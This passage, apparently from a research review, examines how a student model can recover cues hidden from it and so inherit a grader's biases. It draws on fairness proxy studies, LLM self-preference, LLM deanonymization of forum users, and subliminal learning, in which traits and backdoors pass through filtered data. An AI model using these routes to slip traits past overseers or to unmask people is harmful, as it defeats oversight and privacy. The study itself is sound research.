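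Another of their experiments found a grader bias that developers couldn't easily remove by withholding information. Nine language models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. The judges were reacting to something in the answers themselves, which a student would also need to read, so developers would have no separate author column to delete.

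The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This doesn't contradict what Burns and colleagues found, because they compared large students with much smaller graders. But if developers use capable models to grade other capable models, the student and grader may make many of the same mistakes, and the student's own judgement will then be less likely to correct the grader's errors.

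### A cue that is more common in some data than in others

The share of examples in which a cue is misleading can also affect what the student learns. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this with image classifiers. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a grader trained on it may rely on the background to identify the bird. The photographs in which bird and background don't match make up the *minority group*.

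Two shares matter here. One is the minority group's share of the data on which the grader trained, and the other is its share of the data that the grader labels for the student. Liu and colleagues analyse linear models in which the stronger student separates the bird from the background better than the grader does. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels, the part of the student's error that comes from the background is proportional to

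(student's minority share − grader's minority share)²

The grader's own error from the background has the same form, with the minority share of the test data in place of the student's. Suppose the minority share is 40% in the grader's training data, 10% in the student's, and 50% in the test data. The student's term is (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 and the grader's is (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. The student still has less error from other sources, but if the two groups look different enough, it does worse than its grader no matter how many labels it gets.

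This happens because a grader's average verdict is most accurate for a mix of examples like the one it trained on. The student can't represent how the grader's verdicts depend on the background, so it learns the average of those verdicts over its own data. That average is less accurate if the student's data contain a different mix. Similarly, a student that can't see a hidden badge may learn a distorted rule, even without a leak, if badges are much more or less common in its data than in the grader's training data.

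Liu and colleagues tested the theory with five pretrained vision models, which form ten grader–student pairs. They trained only the final layer of each model and tested on balanced data. In one set of runs, they trained the graders on balanced data and raised the minority share in the students' data. In the other, they trained the graders on the original, unbalanced data and raised the students' minority share to 50%. The theory predicts that the student's gain over the grader will usually rise in the first set and fall in the second. The table shows how many of the ten pairs matched this prediction in average accuracy.

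| Dataset | What is correlated | Balanced grader: gain rose | Unbalanced grader: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 10 | 7 |
| BFFHQ | age and gender in photographs of faces | 10 | 8 |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog, and indoor or outdoor scene | 9 | 8 |
| ImageNet-9 | object and background | 7 | 9 |

Developers who notice that a grader relies on a misleading cue might balance the student's data to compensate, but doing so reduced the student's gain from an unbalanced grader in 32 of these 40 comparisons. The ten pairs share five models, so they aren't independent tests.

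Liu and colleagues also propose a fix. After the usual training, they keep only the items the student is most confident about and train it again on those, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with a label less heavily. This improved average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, with a mean relative improvement of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the grader was unbalanced and the student's data were balanced, the confident items came almost entirely from the majority group. The fix therefore works partly by discarding examples where the cue is misleading, which brings the student's mix closer to the grader's.

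These students could see the background. In the experiments with real small models as graders, Burns and colleagues gave the graders no cue that the students couldn't see. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which researchers show the grader a real cue, delete it from the inputs of students of several strengths, and measure how much of the resulting bias each student learns. It is therefore unknown whether students improve faster at inferring a hidden cue or at the task itself as they become more capable.

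## What fairness research found when protected attributes were deleted

Banks, employers and hospitals faced a version of the hidden-badge problem before developers of language models did. Anti-discrimination laws restrict decisions based on race or sex, but a model trained on past decisions can learn the discrimination in them. The simplest precaution is to delete the race or sex column before training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) calls this *fairness through unawareness* and describes it as ineffective, because the remaining features still reveal the deleted attribute. In the forum example's terms, the protected attribute is the badge, the biased past decisions are the grader's labels, and the model trained on them is the student.

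Deleting a protected attribute also leaves the labels unchanged. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, mention three systems that put Black people at a disadvantage without using race as an input. One chose patients for extra care, another rated defendants' risk of reoffending, and the third judged mortgage applications. Adam and colleagues say these models inferred race from other attributes. But at least part of the problem with the patient-care system was its label, because it measured patients' health by the cost of their care.

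### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes the classic objection to deleting protected attributes, an approach it calls "fairness through blindness". An explicit test for membership in a group can be replaced by another test that is nearly equivalent in practice, which the paper calls discrimination based on *redundant encoding*. The best-known example is redlining, in which lenders refuse services to certain neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. The lender doesn't have to ask an applicant's race, because the address stands in for it. Redlining harms a protected group even if the group isn't a majority in the neighborhood, as long as its share of the residents is higher than its share of the whole population.

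Dwork and colleagues' second example involves many features. Deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely doesn't hide that a man is gay, because months or years of online activity also reflect it. They cite a somewhat informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from his male friends' sexual preferences. They add that an encoding like this can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

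An address or a first name is a strong proxy for a protected attribute, and developers can find it by checking each column against that attribute. Many weak proxies are harder to deal with. Suppose a population splits evenly into two groups and each feature predicts the right group 60% of the time. One such feature is nearly useless alone, but if the features' errors are independent, a majority vote of 25 features is right about 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a page of text contains hundreds of words and a model can use all of them.

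### Race in nursing notes and X-rays

Adam and colleagues measured how much information about a deleted attribute remains in text. They collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York who described themselves as Black or white. They removed words that named a race and, from the New York notes, the area codes, neighborhoods and hospitals that indicated it. Then they trained models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

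A model's *AUC* here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white patient. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model, which combined two classifiers based on word counts, reached 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Also removing the 25 most telling words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUC only to 0.73.

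Several kinds of words hinted at a patient's race. "Sickle" and "asthma" pointed to Black patients, who have higher rates of those conditions. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, although nurses should note these symptoms in everyone. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. In one example, adding a sentence that described the family as "loving and caring" changed a language model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to white.

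People did much worse than models. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the notes to each of 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The physicians called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they claimed to have "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time. Developers who read the forum's answers and see no sign of the badge have therefore learned little about whether a model could find one.

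Medical images revealed race even more strongly. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. The possible proxies it tested were much weaker predictors. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached at most 0.65, while the images gave more than 0.95.

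Gichoya and colleagues also damaged the images. After they filtered out everything but fine texture, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray, yet a model could still predict race well. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as accurately as the whole. The researchers concluded that making such models "colorblind" by removing features could be impossible, because they couldn't trace the information about race to any particular feature.

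Heart ultrasound videos reveal less about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and the race predictions didn't carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

These imaging studies tested only whether a model could recover patients' race from the images. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models use race and produce different results for different groups, but they didn't test whether a model trained to find disease relies on it.

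### How much of the bias gets through

Adam and colleagues tested whether a model would rely on race inferred from patients' notes by adding an invented history of biased treatment to real notes. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults and randomly labeled half of them as having a condition that called for treatment. Among those with the condition, they labeled white patients as treated more often than Black patients, for example 80% of the time versus 70%. They then trained a model to predict treatment from the condition label and the notes, with all mentions of race removed.

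When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by 3 points, and when the rates differed by 30 points, the recommendations differed by nearly 10. Hiding race therefore removed about two-thirds of the bias.

The forum example gives a similar figure. When style gives away the badge with accuracy *r* = 0.8, the student adds an average of 0.34 to the scores of badge-holders and 0.16 to everyone else's. The difference is 0.18, or 36% of the grader's own bonus of 0.5. In general, the share of the bias that gets through is

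(2*r* − 1)²

This is 64% at *r* = 0.9 and 81% at *r* = 0.95, so a student that gets moderately better at inferring the badge can undo much of the benefit of hiding it. The match with the hospital notes is only rough, because the notes contain many clues of different strengths and the model learned from only a few thousand patients.

Ceccon and colleagues ran a broader test on seven datasets, using one of them twice with different protected attributes. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. They then trained models on this data without the protected attribute and tested them against the original labels. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the model gave a favorable prediction to people whose original label was favorable. The table shows this gap and how well the remaining features predicted the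 protected attribute.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
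| Fitzpatrick17k skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap grew most where the other features best predicted the attribute. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, even changing every favorable label in the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference. The datasets differ in other ways too, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the attribute. As the attribute became harder to predict, biased labels widened the gap less.

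Bias can remain even when the gap is small. In the three datasets with the weakest proxies, the models also gave fewer favorable predictions to deserving members of the advantaged group. They had no way to identify the people whose labels were wrong, so they became stricter with everyone. A student that can't infer the badge may similarly become too lenient with everyone.

### Employers who guessed

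Hiding information can also change how people decide. Many US states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctly Black or white.

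Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. White applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before laws banned the question, and 43% more afterwards. Agan and Starr separated the effect of the laws from other changes over the same period by comparing these employers with the many that had never asked about records.

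Agan and Starr conclude that employers guessed at criminal records from race and exaggerated the difference between the groups. An earlier version of their study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), includes figures that suggest how large the exaggeration may have been. It cites estimates that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction, a difference of 19 points. Applicants without a conviction got callbacks 5.2 percentage points more often than applicants with one. An employer who knew only an applicant's race and used these figures correctly would have favored white applicants by about 0.19 × 5.2, or 1 point. The racial gap in callbacks grew by about 4 points. Conviction rates for young men applying to these jobs may differ from the national ones, but the difference between the groups would have to be about 77 points to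 explain the whole increase.

Studies of actual employment disagree about the laws' overall effect. The Washington Examiner's *Study*, a news report, describes one analysis in which Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have jobs after the laws took effect. In another, the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women.

According to the formula for the average label, a student with plenty of data would infer a hidden cue as often as it actually occurs. The employers lacked such data and relied on their impressions. A language model also starts with associations from its earlier training, and a small set of labels may not be enough to correct the exaggerated ones.

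### Using the attribute in training and then hiding it

Some fairness methods use the protected attribute during training but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods *disparate learning processes*. A typical one penalizes the model during training if it accepts one group more often than another. The finished model isn't given anyone's group, so its developers can say it treats everyone alike.

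Lipton and colleagues argue that deleting a protected attribute may not stop a model from treating groups differently. Suppose the other features *x* determine the group *z* exactly, so that *z* = *g*(*x*). Any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses the group then gives the same results as the rule *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which uses only *x*. A sufficiently powerful model can learn the second rule without seeing the attribute.

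A different problem appears when the features reveal the group only partly. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates and past hiring decisions based only on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5, so men got most of the jobs. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for unequal hiring rates. It hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone wouldn't have got them the job. The penalty lowered the model's agreement with the past decisions from 96% to 74%.

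They saw the same effect, though smaller, with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. To simulate discrimination, they changed 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features barely predicted gender (AUC 0.59). Even so, the penalty changed 43 applicants in the test data from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled the men's.

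A rule that uses group membership can set a different threshold for each group, which keeps the people within each group in order of merit. Lipton and colleagues prove that no group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates can be more accurate than the best rule of this kind.

Hiding badges from the student can distort its ranking within a group even without a penalty. Among answers by people without badges, the forum grader ranks right ones above wrong ones. At *r* = 0.95, however, the student ranks a wrong answer that sounds expert above a right one that sounds plain, because it treats the expert-sounding answer as if its writer had a badge.

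*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner et al., 2022) found that a penalty for unequal outcomes can also make a network better at recognizing the attribute. The easiest way to equalize acceptance rates is to accept more borderline cases from one group and fewer from the other, which requires the network to tell the groups apart.

Researchers trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict one label, such as "attractive" or "smiling", with a penalty if the rate of positive predictions differed between two groups, such as men and women. They tried 72 combinations of label and group, each with 12 penalty strengths. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from its last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the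 label was "attractive" and the groups were men and women, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

A classifier can read the group from the last layer, but that doesn't prove the network uses it. To check, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network with one output for the task and another for the group. A weighted sum of the two outputs matched the penalized network's decisions about as well as a copy retrained from a new random start. They then replaced each person's group output with the median output of the opposite group. With the strongest penalties on the "attractive" task, about 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they only retrained the network. On the "smiling" task, few decisions changed, and they couldn't tell whether the network was using the group.

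Developers who notice that their student favors badge-holders might add this kind of penalty while keeping the badge out of its inputs. The student could then become better at spotting badge-holders, and it could mark down newcomers who write like them. Lohaus and colleagues didn't test methods that train a network to erase the attribute from its internal representation, and they don't expect their results to apply to those methods. Another technique gives the model the attribute during training and later sets it to the same value for everyone. It doesn't demand equal outcomes, so it doesn't give the model this incentive to infer the attribute.

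### How grading differs

The law names the protected attributes, and many datasets record them. Every test above depends on those records, because researchers can't measure how well features predict an attribute that nobody wrote down. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in medical imaging datasets for this reason. A forum records badges, but its developers may not know what else sways the grader, and they can't test whether the remaining data reveals a cue they don't know about.

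Some proxies also carry legitimate information. A model that ignored diabetes because it is more common among Black patients would be a worse medical model. In a forum answer, precise terms and version numbers may reveal the badge and also be signs of a good answer. Suppose that 60% of expert-sounding answers are right and 40% of plain ones, and that the student can't judge correctness in any other way. With the same grader as before and *r* = 0.8, the student scores expert-sounding answers higher by

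0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38

The first part of the 0.38 is deserved, and the second comes from the badge. Stripping out the style would remove both. The labels alone don't show how large each part is, so someone has to check how often each kind of answer is right.

Dwork and colleagues proposed replacing blindness to protected attributes with a rule that similar people must get similar outcomes. For any two people, the probabilities of each outcome may differ by no more than *d*(*x*, *y*), which measures how different the two are for the purposes of the decision. The rule needs an agreed measure of difference, and they acknowledge that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. In practice, they expect to use society's best current approximation. Agreeing on a measure is easier in grading than in most fairness problems, where people disagree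 about what a correct decision would be.

For a programming question, developers can run the code and measure the student's errors directly. They then don't have to require equal pass rates for badge-holders and newcomers, since badge-holders should pass more often if they are right more often. Measuring errors directly is harder when people can't reliably check the work, which is the situation that led Burns and colleagues to study weak graders. It may be impossible when the labels record preferences, because the people who give them may disagree about which answer is better.

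## How well language models recover style, source and topic

Hiding a cue fails when graders react to it and the student can infer it from what it still sees. Classifiers that only counted words could recover patients' race from nursing notes, and today's language models can use much more of the information in a text. An answer's style, source and topic can all sway a grader. In most experiments on these cues, researchers ask a model directly to guess a hidden fact, so the results show how well it can infer the fact but not whether it relies on it.

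### Style

People who compare two chatbot answers tend to pick the longer one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that longer answers win more often in preference datasets, that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length, and that model rankings from crowdsourced votes change substantially once researchers control for length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They checked how often each feature appears in the answers people prefer, using 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that many open reward models are trained on. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

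They also ran a controlled test of each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to contain more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so the model had rewritten both versions in each pair. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. So did four reward models trained on the same dataset and three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The commercial models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

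A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the student even when the student learns the labels correctly. For example, a student that has learned that lists win 65.5% of the time would always pick a list over an otherwise equal answer, because the list is more likely to win. The results for jargon fit this account, since annotators favored it only slightly but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

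Developers have tried to train newer reward models not to favour long answers, and some of these models now penalise length too much. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths questions. Each question came with a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging 171 words, and the same correct answer padded to about 477 words. One older model usually chose the padded answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded. Several newer models sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

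All five models penalized hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Every model also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports weaker effects, with a consistent but modest length bias in human choices and little influence from length, sentiment or politeness taken singly. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people vote between chatbots, lists length, confidence and emojis as possible biases, partly because some voters may not read both answers carefully, but doesn't measure them.

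Length, lists and hedges are part of the text the student has to judge, so developers can't withhold them without editing the answers. Correcting for a single feature may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length, for example, redirects training toward features that correlate with it, such as formatting or tone.

### Source

Employers reacted to the names on job applications, and graders can similarly react to an author's name or reputation. A language model used as a grader may favor its own writing.

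In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then picked the better summary from pairs that included one of its own and one by a person or another model. All three favored their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. The researchers also asked each model which of the two summaries it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

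A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. Models that the researchers had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. On the other dataset, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

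Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference. GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the two summaries changed places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Recognition was harder when the models saw one summary at a time, as many graders do, and only GPT-4 then did noticeably better than guessing. An earlier study that used short fables found the opposite ranking, with GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

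These models are now old, and the results don't show whether current ones recognize themselves better. Fein and colleagues found a related effect in the five reward models they tested, which systematically rewarded or penalized answers according to how closely the writing resembled that of particular language models. The researchers could reduce the biases about length and hedging by removing one direction from a model's internal activations, but this didn't work for the bias about model style.

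If the grader reacts to an answer's human author, the student has to infer something about that person. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes *authorship attribution*, which picks the most likely author from a list, from *author profiling*, which infers traits such as age. In the forum example, profiling is enough to recover the withheld cue, because the student only needs to know what kind of person wrote an answer.

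*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models infer personal facts from the comments of 520 Reddit users, with about 11 comments each. The researchers read the comments and recorded each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status where they could work them out, then asked nine models to infer the same facts. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It was right about sex in 98% of cases and about income in 63%. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that turn.

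By the forum example's formula, a student that could infer a badge as accurately as GPT-4 inferred sex would let about 91% of the bias through. But Staab and colleagues chose parts of Reddit where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only the facts that they themselves were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible. A single forum answer would usually reveal less.

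Larger models did better in this test. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was right 51% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version was right 66% of the time. This supports the assumption in the forum example that *r* grows with the size of the student.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that deleted every place, person, organization, date, age and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The model could still use regional slang, local phrases and context. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on facts of increasing difficulty, as rated by the people who labeled them.

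| Difficulty for a person | Original comments | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Deletion helped most with the easiest facts, which writers had usually stated outright. It also helped at level 4, where people often had to look something up, such as the name of a local drink. It helped much less at levels 3 and 5, although level 5 contains only about two dozen facts.

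By 2026, language models could often name a writer as well as profile them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts as a profile, and the researchers removed names, handles and links. They then gave an AI agent with web access a search prompt based on the profile. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

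This agent started from a model's description of the posts, so it didn't depend on the writers' own wording. The description still contained their careers, interests and locations. Paraphrasing a forum answer likewise changes the vocabulary and punctuation but keeps what the writer knows and chooses to mention. If the answer refers to a bug that only a specialist would have met, the paraphrase will too.

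Lermen and colleagues caution that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. The agent also had web access, which a student usually doesn't have while it learns from labels. In a second test, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles and allowed only 1% of the matches to be wrong. An older method that used no language model found 0.1% of the true matches. Using a language model to help search for similar profiles raised this to 4.4%, and having the model reason about the best candidates raised it to 45.1%. A reward model that scores each answer in a single pass, without written reasoning, would probably miss much of what the reasoning step found.

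Memory can also inflate scores for naming authors. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found that larger models were good at attributing passages from novels, but much of that skill may have come from memorizing the books. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 raised its accuracy by only about 13% on novels left out of the training set. Staab and colleagues checked whether models had memorized the Reddit comments in their study and found little beyond common quotes and web addresses. For withholding, it makes little difference whether a student recognizes a famous forum member from memory or infers who wrote the text, because it can pick up the grader's respect for that person either way.

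### Topic

Graders know some subjects better than others. None of these studies counted human graders' mistakes by subject, but the maths test by Fein and colleagues shows what can happen when a model grader can't judge the subject well. The older reward model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and scored them by length instead.

Developers can hardly hide the topic from the student. They could remove the name of the forum section, but an answer about Fortran would still contain Fortran code, and the student needs to see that code to judge the answer. The student can therefore learn which topics the grader is weak on, as well as what the grader rewards.

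Suppose half the answers on the forum are about Python, which the grader knows well, and half are about Fortran, which the grader barely knows. For Python, being right adds 60 percentage points to an answer's pass rate and a confident tone adds 10. For Fortran, being right adds 10 points and a confident tone adds 40. Right answers and confident answers are equally common in both languages, and tone is unrelated to correctness. A student that couldn't tell the languages apart would learn the averages:

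- being right adds (60 + 10) ÷ 2 = 35 points
- sounding confident adds (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points

A student that cannot tell the two languages apart would therefore rank a hesitant right answer above a confident wrong one in both. But if it can tell them apart, it learns a separate rule for each, and for Fortran it scores the confident wrong answer 30 points higher. The extra information makes the student worse at judging Fortran, where people most need its help.

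Some topic errors do less harm. If the grader passes every kind of answer about Fortran 20 percentage points more often, the student learns that bias. But a reward model usually compares answers to the same question, and the bias raises both equally, so their order doesn't change. The bias matters if the student issues pass-or-fail verdicts or compares answers to different questions.

Staab and colleagues' study includes a case much like withholding. The people who labeled the Reddit profiles could see which subreddit, or themed forum, each comment came from, but the models couldn't. For 51 of the labels, people needed the subreddit's name, as when someone posted in the forum for Houston. GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone, which shows that a model can often reconstruct context that the labelers had and it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden names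 made these labels more accurate, whereas a forum grader's badge causes mistakes, and because the researchers didn't train GPT-4 on the labels.

### Hints spread over many examples

In all these cases, the model can infer the cue from the text it is given. A model can also learn a hidden fact from thousands of training examples, none of which reveals it alone.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could identify a city after training on its distances to other cities. They called Paris "City 50337" and gave the model statements such as the distance from City 50337 to Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no single distance would reveal the city, and added noise so that the model couldn't match the figures to ones it had memorized. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples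 per city. Then they asked the model which city each number stood for, without showing it any distances or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time.

The model could also use the fact. When asked to pick a common food in the unnamed city from a list that included foods from neighboring countries, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. This skill is called *out-of-context reasoning* because the model uses information from its training that isn't in the prompt.

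A second task is closer to learning from a grader's noisy marks. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of individual coin flips, where a coin might land heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers calculated that telling such coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were inaccurate, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to "80%" than models trained on the 70% coin did. From this difference, the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A student could similarly pick up a modest difference in pass rates from many marks.

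The skill was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complex tasks. GPT-3.5 struggled to state some of the more complex arithmetic functions it had learned to compute. When the researchers mixed two functions and named neither, it did better than guessing but still poorly. That task is the closest to inferring a hidden cue, because the examples contain no label like "City 50337" for the model to attach what it learns to. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks on which the researchers compared the two models, which suggests that the skill improves with scale, though the models may differ in other ways. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex reasoning that would matter for safety.

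Later results are mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots and then showed it sample replies. It often identified Pangolin, which answers only in German, but mostly failed to identify one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and one that favors words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. A student model that has read a lot about how people judge each other faces a similar task when it infers from a set of marks what kind of grader gave them.

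Newer models that reason before they answer are better at combining facts they learned separately. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), such reasoning helped models do this, and the benefit carried over to data unlike their training data. The training data stated those facts, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning also helps a model discover a pattern that no example states, such as a grader's habit.

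Models can sometimes put a learned habit into words. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study that trained models to always choose the riskier of two options. The training data never described this pattern, but the models could then describe themselves as risky. Narrow training can also change behavior elsewhere. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that was trained to give birds their 19th-century names and then acted as if it lived in that century. A student trained on marks that favor badge-holders might similarly come to defer to experts on other subjects, though neither paper tests this.

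### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal learning* is a stranger route, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the main experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
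2. They throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student model on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights. Their explanation is that the instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait amounts to a small change in the shared model. When the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated material, training moves its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the trait too. A reader sees nothing about cats in the numbers, so a filter that looks for mentions of cats can't find the problem.

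Models have passed on more than animal preferences by the same route. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that code and written reasoning can carry a trait, as numbers can. It also follows chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Where the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions earlier work in which teachers passed on backdoors, hidden behaviors set off by a trigger. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often picked up traits similar to the teacher's, so a test for the exact trait could miss part of the effect.

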